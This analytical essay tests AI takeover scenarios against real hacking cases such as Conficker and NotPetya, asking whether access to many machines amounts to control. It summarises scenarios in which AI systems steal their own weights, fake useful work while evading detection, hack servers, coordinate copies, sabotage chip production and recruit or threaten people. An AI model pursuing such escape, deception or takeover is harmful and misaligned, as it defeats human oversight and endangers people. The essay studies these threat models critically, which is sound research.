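# Access to many computers and coordinated control of them: what hacking cases show about AI takeover scenarios

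## The difference between having access to machines and directing them

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain lasting power over human affairs without people's consent. Many accounts of how one could happen include the AI breaking into computers, often a very large number of them, and from then on treat those computers as the AI's own. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk quoted in *A critique of AI takeover scenarios*, imagines AI systems infiltrating computers worldwide until they can "disable or control" most other people's equipment. Disabling equipment is very different from controlling it. Hackers have often disabled thousands of machines, but they have much more rarely got thousands of machines to do different things as part of one plan.

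### How an intrusion proceeds

Access is the ability to run commands or read data on a system without its owner's permission. An intruder usually starts with a foothold, which is one compromised machine or account inside a network from which they may go further. For example, an employee might open a malicious attachment, or the intruder might log in to a company's remote-access service with a stolen password. From there the intruder looks around, collects more passwords and moves from machine to machine (lateral movement). According to *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain* (Assante and Lee, 2015), intruders usually study the target, choose a way in, get in and set up a channel for sending orders before they explore, spread and copy data.

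That channel is called command and control. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods, uses the term for the techniques by which intruders communicate with the systems they have compromised. Typically, a compromised machine contacts a server the intruder runs, using messages that look like ordinary internet traffic, then picks up instructions and returns the results. Capable groups keep several channels open in case defenders find one, according to Assante and Lee, and some channels into well-protected networks are slow and one-way. Despite its name, command and control only carries messages, and the intruder still has to work out which orders are worth sending.

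### Office networks and operational technology

Office networks consist of laptops, mail servers and databases, which store and move information. Operational technology consists of the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and turbines. NIST, the US standards agency, compares the two in its 2023 guide to securing operational technology. An office can reboot a faulty server, but a plant may be unable to because the process has to keep running. Automated tools update office software, while plant engineers test each change and schedule outages days or weeks ahead. Office computers last three to five years. Plant equipment lasts ten to fifteen, and often only one vendor can service it.

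These differences both help and hinder an intruder. Old equipment without modern protection is easy to command. In *Helping IT and OT Defenders Collaborate*, Fink and McKenzie (2019) found controllers that accept any command or software update without checking who sent it. But the paper also describes every control system as a unique combination of sensors, controllers and computers, with specialist staff who know its oddities.

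Green, Krotofil and Abbasi argue in *On the Significance of Process Comprehension for Conducting Targeted ICS Attacks* (2017) that crude disruption of an industrial system can be easy, but causing a chosen physical effect requires what they named process comprehension. This means understanding the parts and properties of a system that let it deliver its service, such as water treatment, safely. They use this distinction to explain why people call attacks on industrial systems both easy and impossible. On the small test plant they used, no single device provided complete information about the system.

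### The objection

Access can be measured by counting machines. A report that malware reached 40,000 machines is informative even if nobody knows what the machines are for. Coordinated control means getting many compromised systems to do different, well-timed things that together serve one goal, so it depends on the goal and the timetable as well as the machines. The same 40,000 machines might be ample for one goal and useless for another, and they might serve a third only if the intruder can act before the owner wipes and reinstalls them. A count of machines, however large, therefore does not settle how much an intruder can make happen, which is the objection to takeover stories that assume an AI that hacks many machines can also direct them.

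*The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), a study of hacking by states by the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer, makes the same distinction by defining control to cover both the targeted system and the effects that an attacker produces through it. An intruder can have a great deal of control over the system and little over the effects. In a shorter version for the Modern War Institute, Maschmeyer writes that such attackers "never fully control a target system" and usually know its design only in part, and that gaining more control tends to make their operations slower or less intense. "Never" is too strong for a lone laptop, which an intruder with administrator rights controls about as fully as its owner does. It is much more plausible for a hospital or a power company, where the effects of an attack depend on hundreds of other machines and on the staff.

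Prices give a rough measure of the gap between having access to machines and directing them. Cormac Herley's *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* reports an underground market that paid $100 to $180 per thousand compromised machines in developed countries, so the ability to run any program on a stranger's computer sold for less than twenty cents. One botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one operator, sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 and apparently earned its owners $2.7 million. These figures date from before ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, became the standard criminal business. Some victims are now worth far more because criminals found a better way to use their access.

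### Three bottlenecks

An intruder with many machines runs short of attention first. Operational bandwidth is the number of intrusions an attacker can run at once, given the people or agents available to make decisions. Email scams that promise a share of a fortune have a similar limit. Sending a million messages costs almost nothing, but the swindler must correspond at length with each person who replies before any money arrives, and can keep up only so many of these exchanges.

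Governments run into the same limit. An article in War on the Rocks says that US Cyber Command, the American military's hacking force, takes weeks or months over operations that could help within hours. It attributes the delay to how the force is organised, not to its technology. If that is right, more and faster decision-makers could remove much of the delay, and operational bandwidth would be the bottleneck that AI most obviously affects.

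Situational understanding means knowing what a compromised system does, what depends on it and what a change to it will cause. Fink and McKenzie describe security staff who ran a routine scan of an office network without knowing that it connected to a building's control system. The staff had permission, proper tools and no wish to break anything, but the scan set off the sprinklers in a server room and did millions of dollars of damage. The owner of a system may not understand it any better. The organisation, a composite of several real ones that Fink and McKenzie call "XYZ Corp.", had an estimated 20,000 networked devices tied to physical systems and no breakdown of them by type, so an intruder would have had no such inventory to steal. Fink and McKenzie estimate that an attacker may need months or years after first getting in to work out what a control system does and how far software can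 push it.

Human-run processes are the work by people that a system depends on: repair, manual operation, supply and authorisation. A thief with a stolen bank password can order a transfer in seconds, but the bank reverses it once somebody notices the fraud. The thief therefore needs a "money mule", who receives the transfer and sends the money on in a form the bank cannot take back. Each mule can handle one or two transfers. Herley concludes that the supply of mules, not of passwords, limits the whole trade.

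AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, applies the same reasoning to takeover. AI systems depend on processors that last about five to seven years, power plants that people operate, and spare parts that other people make. An AI that killed everyone tomorrow would soon lose the machines it ran on. It might try to learn all that work first, but AI Impacts argues that people would notice an AI practising chip manufacture far more readily than one concealing its intentions. A commenter objected that the group's post never considers how an AI would try to solve the problem, and so misses obvious partial fixes. The objection has some merit, because dependence on people is a strong reason not to get rid of them but a much weaker obstacle to an AI that pays, deceives or threatens them. AI Impacts does consider that route, but replies only that winning over everyone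 with the relevant skills, across the world, would be harder than winning over a chosen few.

### Identical and fitted instructions

Some uses of many machines avoid these bottlenecks. An attacker can give every compromised machine the same instruction, such as to send spam or erase its disk. The attacker writes the instruction once and the command channel copies it, so it takes about as much work for ten machines as for a million. Instructions fitted to each machine take work for each one, because somebody has to find out what each system is before deciding what it should do. Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* makes much the same distinction, between attacks whose total effort hardly depends on the number of victims and attacks that take effort for each victim.

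Let F be the fixed effort of preparing an attack. Sending an identical instruction to N machines takes roughly F + eN, where e, the effort of reaching one more machine, is close to zero. Sending instructions fitted to each system takes roughly F + cK, where K is the number of different systems and c is the effort of understanding one of them and writing orders for it. The effort of fitting instructions therefore depends on K rather than N. Ten thousand home routers of the same model with the same settings count as one system, while two waterworks with different pumps and valves count as two. The formula leaves out the effort of making fitted instructions work together in the right order, which depends on how many of the systems affect one another.

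When c is more than trivial, large numbers quickly become unaffordable. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of dogs' names. A few people may use their dog's name as their bank password, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, explain why ransomware makes the same threat to every victim. Nearly everyone wants their files back. A different threat would extract more from almost any given victim, but a person used to have to spend time finding it. Attackers could therefore target many victims or tailor their threats to each one, but rarely both. Carlini and colleagues argue that language models reduce the human work per victim enough to change this.

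One test searched half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the failed energy company, for passwords. A conventional scanning tool found just over 300, and nearly a third of what it flagged was wrong. A language model found over 600, and more than 95% of what it flagged was right. The cheapest models cost $60 to $100 for the whole collection, against $1.50 for the conventional tool. The comparison with a human reader matters more, since reading the collection at thirty seconds an email would take over 4,000 hours. However, a mailbox is a favourable case because everything the model had to understand was already in writing, which is not true of a pumping station.

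### What the intruder wants

How much control an intruder needs depends on the aim, and four aims are worth keeping apart.

Stealing data requires the least control over the machines. The thief has to read and copy files, can work out later what they mean, and would prefer that the victim's systems keep running normally. This is why theft scales well even against industrial targets. Assante and Lee describe a campaign that used a program called Havex to gather information from thousands of industrial sites over at least three years.

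To damage a system, an attacker must be able to change it as well as read it, but needs little knowledge if any damage will do. The same order to erase all disks can go to every machine, and it is very harmful if the disks belong to a hospital. Precise damage is much harder. Assante and Lee rate simply blocking an industrial control system as significantly easier than manipulating the process in a designed way, and they count reliable physical destruction among the harder attacks. An attacker who wants to cause such destruction has to build an attack for the particular plant and test it on similar equipment.

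To coerce an owner, an attacker has to withhold something the owner needs, such as the key that unlocks the files, or threaten further harm. The threat has to reach someone who can comply and who believes both that the attacker can carry it out and that giving in will help. If a company complies, its own staff, who already know the system, do the work specific to it. Coercion is therefore a way around the second bottleneck, but it gives the attacker influence over the owner's decision without direct control of the machines, and an owner with good backups may refuse.

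The fourth aim, running a system for one's own ends, is the most demanding. An intruder who wants to keep using a power station has to supply it with fuel, repairs and workers, and stop its owner from shutting it down. All three bottlenecks apply at once, for as long as the intruder uses the station. The ranking holds only between systems of similar complexity, because a hijacked home computer that sends spam also serves the intruder's ends and needs almost no attention. A takeover would not require running every system. An AI might need to run some data centres and power plants, coerce a few governments and merely disable the rest.

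### The reply, and what would count as evidence

Those who think access amounts to control answer that AI agents remove the bottlenecks. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, using tools and acting on the results over many steps. On this view, copies of an agent could supply as many operators as there are computers to run them, and each copy could read the manuals, diagrams and emails of the system it had entered. People would provide whatever else was needed, because the agents paid or tricked them or because people had already put AI in charge.

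The objection would be supported by an attacker who had wide access, skilled staff and plenty of time but whose effects were still crude, brief or unintended, or by an owner who restored service by hand. It would also be supported by agents that break in easily and then stall because the next step depends on learning what an unfamiliar system does. Agents that carry on many different intrusions at once with few human decisions, or that divide a job among themselves and stay coordinated, would support the reply. The strongest support for the reply would be an agent that produced a chosen effect in a physical system it had never encountered before, or large numbers of staff who carried out an agent's instructions.

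Some of this evidence comes from cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where researchers can safely try out attacks and measure them. A range without repair crews, customers or staff who might notice an attack can test the first two bottlenecks but not the third. Real incidents include those people, but many intruders never tried to direct the machines they had access to. Assante and Lee point out that spying on an industrial system is often worth significantly more to the attacker than damaging it. An intruder who had access to a thousand networks and never directed them may have been unable to coordinate them, or may have had no reason to.

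## How published AI takeover scenarios get from hacking to control

Karnofsky's remark about disabling or controlling other people's equipment comes from an essay arguing that AI systems could defeat all of humanity even if none of them were smarter than a person. He made the same case in an interview, *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (2023), where he stressed that AI systems, unlike people, can be copied. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who believe that superhuman AI would kill everyone, tell the story of an AI named Sable in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. SuperSummary's study guide of the same title summarises the story. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a fictional company, OpenBrain, loses control of its AI systems. The forum post *Memetic Judo #2* lists things an AI without a body could do over the internet,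 including building a botnet.

The authors vouch for their details to different degrees. Yudkowsky and Soares treat only the ending as a prediction. They explain in *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?* that they chose an especially slow and comprehensible path and wanted to convey how many options an escaped AI would have. Kokotajlo and colleagues offer a best guess, based partly on about 25 tabletop exercises, and warn that it is much less grounded after 2026. Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, praises the vividness of their scenario but complains that they don't seriously analyse any alternatives. They did write a second ending in which people keep control, but that doesn't establish how likely either ending is.

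### What the AI breaks into

In these accounts, the AI mostly uses hacking to get computers to run on, or money to pay for them. It rarely uses hacking to get machines that act in the physical world.

The botnet in *Memetic Judo #2* consists of hundreds or thousands of hacked consumer devices and servers, which run copies of the AI, break encryption and overload websites. An intruder can use a machine this way without understanding what its owner does with it, but the hardware matters a great deal. The post assumes a model of between a few hundred gigabytes and a few terabytes, and leaves open whether a large language model could run across many small machines. If the model takes up one terabyte and each home computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, it would take about 63 computers to hold a single copy in memory, and a thousand computers would hold about sixteen copies. These would run slowly,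 because the parts of each copy would have to exchange data over home internet connections. Hacked servers in a data centre would do much better, but there are fewer of them and their owners watch them more closely.

Sable needs proper hardware too. It steals the eight-terabyte file of its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from Galvanic, the company that built it. According to SuperSummary, it then gets 2,000 GPUs, the processors AI runs on, through a mix of theft, fraud, blackmail and diverted server capacity, which is one per cent of the 200,000 that Galvanic used to test it overnight. Later, in a more consequential intrusion, Sable breaks into Galvanic again and replaces the weights of the company's next product, Sable-mini, with its own design. Galvanic then releases Sable-mini to the public. This is the most convincing route from hacking to control in the four accounts,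 because Sable breaks into one company, whose product it understands better than the staff do, and the company's own customers spread the result.

Karnofsky imagines AI systems finding security holes in the servers of the companies that run them, then faking useful work while using the servers as a headquarters. If people had kept the number of AI systems small, a single AI might hack enough servers to make a few copies of itself, then recruit some human allies to rent the rest. To show that hacking is easy, he cites lists of serious breaches and gloomy quotations about the state of security, which are reasonable evidence that an AI could gain access. He presents worldwide infiltration as one of several ways to win, alongside building robots and researching bioweapons, but he doesn't explain how an AI would get from infiltrating equipment to controlling it. However, he wrote "disable or control",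 and disabling the other side's equipment might be enough in a war.

*AI 2027* relies very little on hacking to explain how AI gains control. OpenBrain's safety team finds that a model named Agent-2 could hack into servers, install copies of itself and evade detection. *AI 2027* calls how well it would manage over the following weeks "unknown and in doubt", and Agent-2 never tries. A later model, Agent-4, is a superhuman hacker but does not escape either, because OpenBrain keeps giving it more responsibility, including for the company's own cybersecurity.

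People carry out the scenario's main intrusions. Chinese agents use an insider's credentials to copy Agent-2's weights in under two hours. The American government retaliates with cyberattacks meant to sabotage the Chinese project, but they do no serious immediate damage because China has cut its data centre's outside connections and divided up its internal network. The success of the theft and the failure of the sabotage fit the earlier ranking of aims by difficulty.

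### Who gives the orders, and what they know

An AI that runs on many computers needs a way to coordinate its copies. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a central copy of the AI Sable, which nobody monitors, coordinates the others worldwide. The book describes Sable's test run as "more like 200,000 brains sharing memories" than like 200,000 people talking. AI in Context made a video version of the scenario, and its note *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that the video replaces this single mind with many separate copies to make Sable resemble current systems. AI in Context thinks the scenario would still be dangerous. That may be right, but separate copies have to tell each other what they have learned, and a copy may misunderstand a message or never receive it.

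Karnofsky discusses coordination only in a footnote, which suggests that AI systems could open email accounts and write to each other. Kokotajlo and colleagues cover it in more detail. In their scenario, large organisations made up of Agent-2 copies are not very effective. OpenBrain trains the next model on research problems that a thousand copies must solve together, but copies don't work as a near-perfect "hive mind" until Agent-5, when 400,000 of them are joined by a shared memory. The AI learns to coordinate through training, which is more believable than copies being able to coordinate as soon as they exist.

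The scenarios are least informative about what an AI must know about the systems it intends to control. Agent-5 learns about OpenBrain from the company's emails and chat messages, and about the government from the officials who consult it for hours a day, so its understanding comes from access that people gave it. Sable sabotages rival companies by corrupting their training runs, which is work an AI might well understand. It also introduces subtle flaws into the manufacture of computer chips. To do that without anyone noticing, it would need to understand the industrial process at that particular factory. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* presents Sable's strategies as illustrations, so its success with the chips is an assumption. Even Sable cannot reach some military AI laboratories, because their networks have no outside connection.

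*Memetic Judo #2* lists causing failures in "important compromised infrastructure" as a way to distract society, but doesn't explain how the AI would find out which failures it could cause. The same gap appears in the published description of *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* (2023), a podcast interview about takeover, which lists using cyberattacks to take over physical infrastructure as one method. The objection applies most directly to this claim, because whoever takes over a power station has to keep it running.

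### The people who keep working

In all four accounts, an AI would need people for some time. *AI 2027* describes this in the most detail. In 2028, workers who have lost their jobs move to special economic zones for high pay, and Agent-5 directs every detail of factory construction there through their phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of that year, the factories make a million robots a month. The AI that succeeds Agent-5 does not kill people until mid-2030, by which time robots can do the work.

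Sable arranges the design of a virus that causes a mild illness and then, about a month later, up to twelve kinds of cancer. Existing drugs are scarce and treat only eight of them. Sable-mini can design a personal cure after studying a patient's genome for an hour, so Sable can choose whom to save, and people devote every GPU in the world to running Sable-mini. A tenth of the population is dead within six months, and the shortage of workers ends resistance to automation. This plan answers AI Impacts' point that an AI that killed everyone tomorrow would soon lose its machines, but it depends on a new virus working as intended the first time and on factories that can produce humanoid robots soon afterwards.

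In Karnofsky's scenario, AI systems recruit allies by paying, deceiving or threatening them, or by promising them better treatment after the takeover. The allies rent servers and buy land in their own names, so an AI headquarters would look like ordinary human property. Other people might build robots without knowing that the AI had put a back door in them. *Memetic Judo #2* adds people who want to harm the world, such as terrorists. It is doubtful about an AI directing research laboratories full of human staff early on, and treats this as a possibility only after the AI has built up money and influence. Cases such as the Colonial Pipeline shutdown help to show whether people would hand over so much.

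The table marks how far each account supports the steps between breaking in and being in charge.

| Account | Gaining access | Directing the copies | Understanding the systems | Keeping people at work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's essay | Asserted, with past breaches as evidence | Numbers argued, coordination assumed | Missing | Argued in outline |
| The Sable story | Asserted, with several possible routes | Asserted | Plausible for AI companies, asserted for chip factories | Central to the plot |
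| *AI 2027* | Hardly needed | Argued, as a trained skill | Argued, from access people grant | Argued at length |
| *Memetic Judo #2* | Argued in general terms, with the hardware in doubt | Missing | Unnecessary for computing power, missing for infrastructure | Types of helper listed |

### Fodor's critique

James Fodor's critique of takeover scenarios covers Karnofsky's essay and texts by Yudkowsky and the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra. Fodor doubts that an AI could greatly speed up science, build decisive weapons quickly or manipulate large numbers of people, and objects that the three writers mostly assume it could.

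Fodor observes that researchers publish over a hundred times as many scientific papers a year as they did about seventy years ago, with no clear acceleration in progress. More researchers, human or artificial, may therefore achieve less than their numbers suggest. Fodor also argues that design is only part of developing a weapon, because even a clever designer needs factories, materials and tests. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years from first design to large-scale production, and a new American aircraft carrier took about ten to build and fit out.

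This is a strong objection to a scenario of Yudkowsky's that Fodor quotes, in which an AI emails DNA sequences to laboratories, persuades somebody to mix the resulting proteins and so obtains a factory for microscopic machines. It also applies to Sable, whose virus has to work without being tested on people. It is weaker against Karnofsky, because he does not depend on any one new weapon. In his main scenario, people spread AI through the economy for profit, and the AI systems may already be operating drones and other military equipment before they turn on anyone.

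Fodor's doubts about manipulation also fit some scenarios better than others. Fodor argues that Napoleon and Genghis Khan commanded loyalty through personal presence and past success, which an AI communicating by text or video would find hard to match, and that authorities could freeze the AI's money and blockade any territory it held. These objections apply less to an AI that rents servers, because the provider only needs to be paid and authorities would have to suspect an account before freezing it. One commenter replied that many people in history have ruled from behind the scenes, and that an AI trained on the internet and on conversations with millions of people would have had plenty of practice at persuasion. Fodor makes a stronger point in saying that such skills need an explanation, since Karnofsky simply stipulates that his AI systems can do anything a person working remotely could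 do.

Fodor quotes Karnofsky's sentence about infiltrating computers worldwide alongside quotations about weapons, but replies with a point about manufacturing and never examines the claim about infiltration. We can't infer much about whether an intruder can direct a hacked power company from the years it takes to build a fighter aircraft, because the company and its equipment already exist.

One of Fodor's other arguments does apply here. Fodor argues that AlphaZero, an AI that mastered the board game Go in about a day by playing against itself, is a poor guide to how fast an AI could do science, because a Go player sees the whole board and knows all the rules. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a similar comparison with the chess program Stockfish, arguing that anyone can predict it will win even though nobody can predict its moves. Stockfish also sees the whole board, whereas an intruder in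 a power company sees only part of the system, and some of the rules are known only to the company's engineers. The intruder could still win, as strong poker players do without seeing their opponents' cards, but the result is harder to predict than that of a game against Stockfish.

### Many fast copies with one goal

The best reply to the objection requires very many competent AIs, not one with extraordinary insight. Karnofsky estimates that training the first AI able to do a remote worker's job might take 10^30 calculations, and running one copy 10^14 a second. Dividing the two gives 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. The computers that trained the AI could therefore run some 300 million copies for a year, and that number is equal to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population.

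Fitted instructions take more effort as the number of different systems grows. If an expert needs three months to understand one system, a plan involving 10,000 of them would take 2,500 years of expert work, more than any hacking group could supply. Ten thousand copies of an AI, each assigned to one system and working ten times as fast as a human expert, would finish in about nine days. They could finish sooner by sharing what they learn, because a copy that works out how one make of controller behaves can tell the others.

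The AI's copies would also have an advantage over any human organisation of that size, in which some members would leak the plan, quarrel or change sides. *Memetic Judo #2* makes this point in answer to the objection that human hackers have the same tools and have not conquered anything. Matching such an AI would take a very large team of experts in perfect agreement, and probably no such team exists. The copies would not all have to succeed, either. If a tenth of them failed, the AI would still have worked out 9,000 systems.

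The argument depends on several premises, and having more copies does not make all of them true:

- The copies have enough computing power, and nobody cuts it off before they finish.
- The information they need exists where they can reach it, and they interpret it correctly.
- Thinking faster shortens most of the work.
- The copies keep to one goal and can fit their actions together.
- People go on doing whatever the copies cannot do.

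Running more copies of an AI helps less with getting correct information than with the scenarios' other premises. If the only diagram of a plant is ten years out of date, a thousand copies that read it can all be wrong. Copies of one model are also likely to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among a thousand independent engineers. If the copies shared what they learned, errors would spread as fast as discoveries. More copies do help find information that is scattered through millions of documents.

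Speed helps only with work that doesn't have to wait for something else. If one of the expert's three months is spent waiting for a plant's next maintenance shutdown, the nine days become about 36, and even infinitely fast copies would need a month. Kokotajlo and colleagues include a similar limit in their scenario. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at thirty times normal speed, but its research on algorithms goes only four times as fast, which they attribute to bottlenecks and diminishing returns to programming. Their example concerns AI research, but an intruder who has to wait for an engineer to log in also faces a bottleneck.

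Karnofsky openly assumes that the AIs share a goal. He asks readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people consistently design AI systems that coordinate to overthrow them. When a commenter asked why the AIs would share a goal, he answered that the question was outside the essay's scope and had no clear answer, though similar training might well produce similar goals. *AI 2027* shows how the premise might fail, since an older model, Agent-3, finds the evidence of Agent-4's disloyalty. In the same group's later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), OpenBrain has two rivals only a month behind it.

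Rival AI systems might still make a deal, as the American and Chinese ones do in *AI 2027*. Sharing a goal would not be enough to coordinate them, because two copies with the same goal can still interfere with each other, for instance if one shuts down a network that the other is using.

Computing power affects every other part of the argument, because the argument depends on large numbers of AI copies, which are hard to hide. A few copies could run unnoticed on rented servers, but hundreds of millions would need a large share of the world's AI data centres. Karnofsky accepts that people who recognised the threat could attack or switch off the few sites that hold most of the servers. His AI systems therefore need a safe headquarters before they can fight openly, and they get it largely through human allies. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 has 400,000 copies and the trust of the American government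 by December 2027, but it still decides against an open coup because people could probably "pull the plug".

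## Conficker and NotPetya: one identical instruction to many machines

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to the next without anyone's help. With little effort, an attacker can use a worm to gain access to a very large number of machines. Worms suit attackers who want every machine to do the same thing. The makers of Conficker, which appeared in November 2008, infected millions of computers and left the instructions for later. NotPetya, which spread in June 2017, carried one built-in instruction to make the data on each machine unreadable, and its makers could not control it after its release.

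### How Conficker's makers reached their machines

Conficker exploited a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had fixed four weeks before the worm appeared. The security firm Qualys estimated that 30 per cent of Windows computers still lacked the fix in January 2009. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security, reports that on 20 November 2008 about 3,000 infected computers an hour were trying to break into a monitoring system at SRI, a research institute. By nine the next morning the figure was 115,000 an hour.

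Nobody knows exactly how many machines Conficker infected. The estimates come mostly from sinkholes, which are servers that defenders set up where infected machines will contact them. A sinkhole records each visitor's IP address, which identifies an internet connection, not a computer. German providers typically changed a customer's address every 24 hours, so one infected laptop could be counted as seven in a week. A whole office, however, could share a single address. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that the sinkholes recorded 223 million different addresses in 2009. Computerwoche's *Conficker group says worm 4.6 million strong* reports that the defenders at one point estimated 4.6 million infections, and that the true number could be higher or lower. The security firm F-Secure put the peak at 15 million, and a year after the worm appeared, estimates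 still ranged from 5 to 13 million.

To receive orders, each machine generated a list of 250 domain names (website addresses) every day and tried to contact them. The worm's makers could reach the machines by registering just one of the names, but anyone trying to stop them had to block all 250 every day. Encryption prevented outsiders who registered a name from giving orders. Researchers soon worked out how the worm generated the list, so they could predict the names.

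In early 2009 Microsoft, several companies that run domains such as .com, independent researchers and ICANN, which coordinates the internet's naming system, formed the Conficker Working Group. The group registered the names before the makers could and pointed them at sinkholes. By 12 February it was ten days ahead. The makers then released a new version, Conficker C, which generated 50,000 names a day across more than a hundred domains, most of them national. It also let infected machines pass updates directly to one another. The group had less than three weeks to persuade the registries to help, and most of them did. But twice in March the group failed to register a name because of human error, and nearly a million machines eventually received the new version.

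### Why they hardly used them

Conficker's makers are known to have used this network for profit only once. In April 2009 they sent the machines running the new version a spam program and fake antivirus software, which removed itself on 3 May. The Rendon Group suspects they had rented the machines to another criminal group. According to Asghari and colleagues, close to a million people bought the fake antivirus, for $50 to $100 each, from a ring that made $72 million. Most of those sales must have come through other routes, or nearly every owner of a machine with the new version would have had to buy it.

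Such modest use has three likely explanations, which fit different periods. The first is that the makers could no longer reach most of the machines once the Working Group was blocking the domain names. This is the best explanation for why the millions of machines still running older versions were used so little, but it does not cover the first two months, when only a few researchers were registering names by hand. *Cyber Security Community Joins Forces to Defeat Conficker Worm*, a report from February 2009, noted that nobody had yet seen the infected computers sending spam or hosting scam websites. The blocking also does not explain the modest use of Conficker C, whose machines could still exchange updates without domain names.

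The makers may also have feared attention. Conficker had infected British, French and German military computers, newspapers were covering it, and Microsoft offered $250,000 for information leading to an arrest. But any fear didn't stop them from releasing a new variant four days after Microsoft announced the reward and Conficker C later that month. Fear fits their silence after April better, because the fake antivirus had made police in several countries more interested in them.

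Finally, Conficker's makers may never have had a plan of their own for it. It was a general-purpose tool, and they may have built it to rent out and then waited for customers. This would explain both the quiet first months and the single short rental. Some researchers suspected it was a decoy or a test of defences, but there is little evidence for either.

None of these explanations involves a lack of staff or of knowledge about the machines. Conficker's makers could have ordered every machine to send spam without knowing what any of them was used for. The case is therefore weak evidence that many machines are hard to direct. It is much stronger evidence that the number of hacked machines is a poor measure of an attacker's power, since the makers had access to millions that they could no longer command or had no use for. An AI that spread through hacked computers would also need a working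 way to send them commands. It could probably build a better one, since machines running Conficker C could already communicate without domain names.

Six years later, nearly a million machines still had the worm, though its makers had abandoned it. In a typical country the number of infected machines fell by 37 per cent a year, and national clean-up campaigns made no visible difference. Asghari and colleagues suggest that some internet providers may not have thought a neutralised worm worth removing. Access that does no obvious harm can last for years because nobody has much reason to remove it.

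### How NotPetya spread

NotPetya reached its first victims through M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian program for filing taxes. About 80 per cent of the country's businesses used it, according to *NotPetya* (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021). The attackers broke into the program's update server and added malware to an update, which customers' computers installed automatically. NotPetya then spread through each company's network, using a Windows exploit that hackers had stolen from the US National Security Agency and passwords found in the memory of infected machines. The passwords let it infect even computers with the latest fixes.

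NotPetya spread too quickly for anyone to respond. At the drug company Merck, it infected about 10,000 machines within ninety seconds and over 40,000 in all, according to SecurityWeek's *Court Rules in Favor of Merck in $1.4 Billion Insurance Claim*. Adam Banks, then head of technology at the Danish shipping company Maersk, says in Computer Weekly's *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk’s tech chief* (2019) that it infected 55,000 PCs and 7,000 servers there within seven minutes.

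The infected machines displayed a ransom demand, but the security firm ESET (2017) found that the attackers had no way to supply a working key to victims who paid. The US government blames the attack on the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, and charged six GRU officers in 2020.

A White House assessment put the total damage from NotPetya at $10 billion. Merck lost $870 million, the delivery company FedEx about $400 million and the snack maker Mondelēz nearly $190 million. Maersk's chairman, Jim Snabe, put its costs at $250 million to $300 million, while Banks later put them at $700 million. In Ukraine, Maschmeyer reports, NotPetya disabled an estimated 500,000 computers and reduced the year's national income by about 0.5 per cent. The computer count comes from one anonymous expert and is much less certain than the losses companies reported. In Pennsylvania, two hospitals and dozens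 of clinics belonging to Heritage Valley lost their cardiology, radiology and surgery systems for about a week, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020).

Losses also spread from the companies that NotPetya infected to their customers. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) found that these knock-on losses multiplied the initial fall in profits about fourfold, and that customers with few alternative suppliers lost more. NotPetya's makers did not need to know which companies depended on which to cause this damage.

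### What its makers could not control

NotPetya also infected companies in Russia, including the oil producer Rosneft, the gas company Gazprom and, according to VOA, the metals company Evraz. Rosneft said it had switched to a reserve system and that neither oil production nor refining had stopped (Fortune, 2017). ESET concluded that NotPetya's makers had underestimated how far it would spread. It searched for vulnerable machines only on local networks, but many foreign companies had private connections to branches or partners in Ukraine, and it spread abroad through those connections.

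Russia may have welcomed some of the foreign damage. Steinberg and colleagues think it wanted to punish foreign companies for doing business in Ukraine, which would make Maersk the kind of victim it intended. It is much harder to see why Russian military intelligence would have wanted to infect Rosneft.

How badly a company suffered depended on details the attackers could hardly have known. Banks says an administrator with power over Maersk's whole network had logged in to the machine running M.E.Doc the day before the attack. NotPetya found that administrator's password first and so gained access to nearly everything. Banks guesses it would have reached only 400 to 500 machines if Maersk had granted such powers more sparingly.

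The same hackers tried to keep their next worm, BadRabbit, under tighter control. They made the encryption reversible, and a victim had to click on a fake software update before the worm could infect a machine. According to Maschmeyer, BadRabbit took twelve months to develop, compared with six for NotPetya, and hit only about 200 targets. Maschmeyer sees in the two worms a general trade-off between speed, intensity and control. Despite these precautions, 65 per cent of BadRabbit's victims were in Russia.

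### How Maersk rebuilt its network

Maersk handled nearly a fifth of the world's shipping capacity in 2017. NotPetya stopped cranes from loading or unloading at 17 of its 76 port terminals and cut off its booking system. Staff took hours to disconnect the global network. After some days they were taking orders through WhatsApp and personal Gmail accounts and keeping records on paper.

Maersk had backups of most of its servers but not of its domain controllers, the roughly 150 machines that determine who may use which system. Each was supposed to restore the others, but NotPetya disabled nearly all of them at once. One survived because a power cut had disconnected it. Steinberg and colleagues place it in Ghana, whereas Banks, in Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025), places it in Lagos. Staff flew its data to Britain, which Banks thinks saved up to four weeks.

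Maersk then reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. Snabe said this would normally take at least six months, according to CIO Dive. Full recovery took two to three months. In the meantime, shipping volume fell by about 20 per cent, but 95 per cent of containers still arrived on time.

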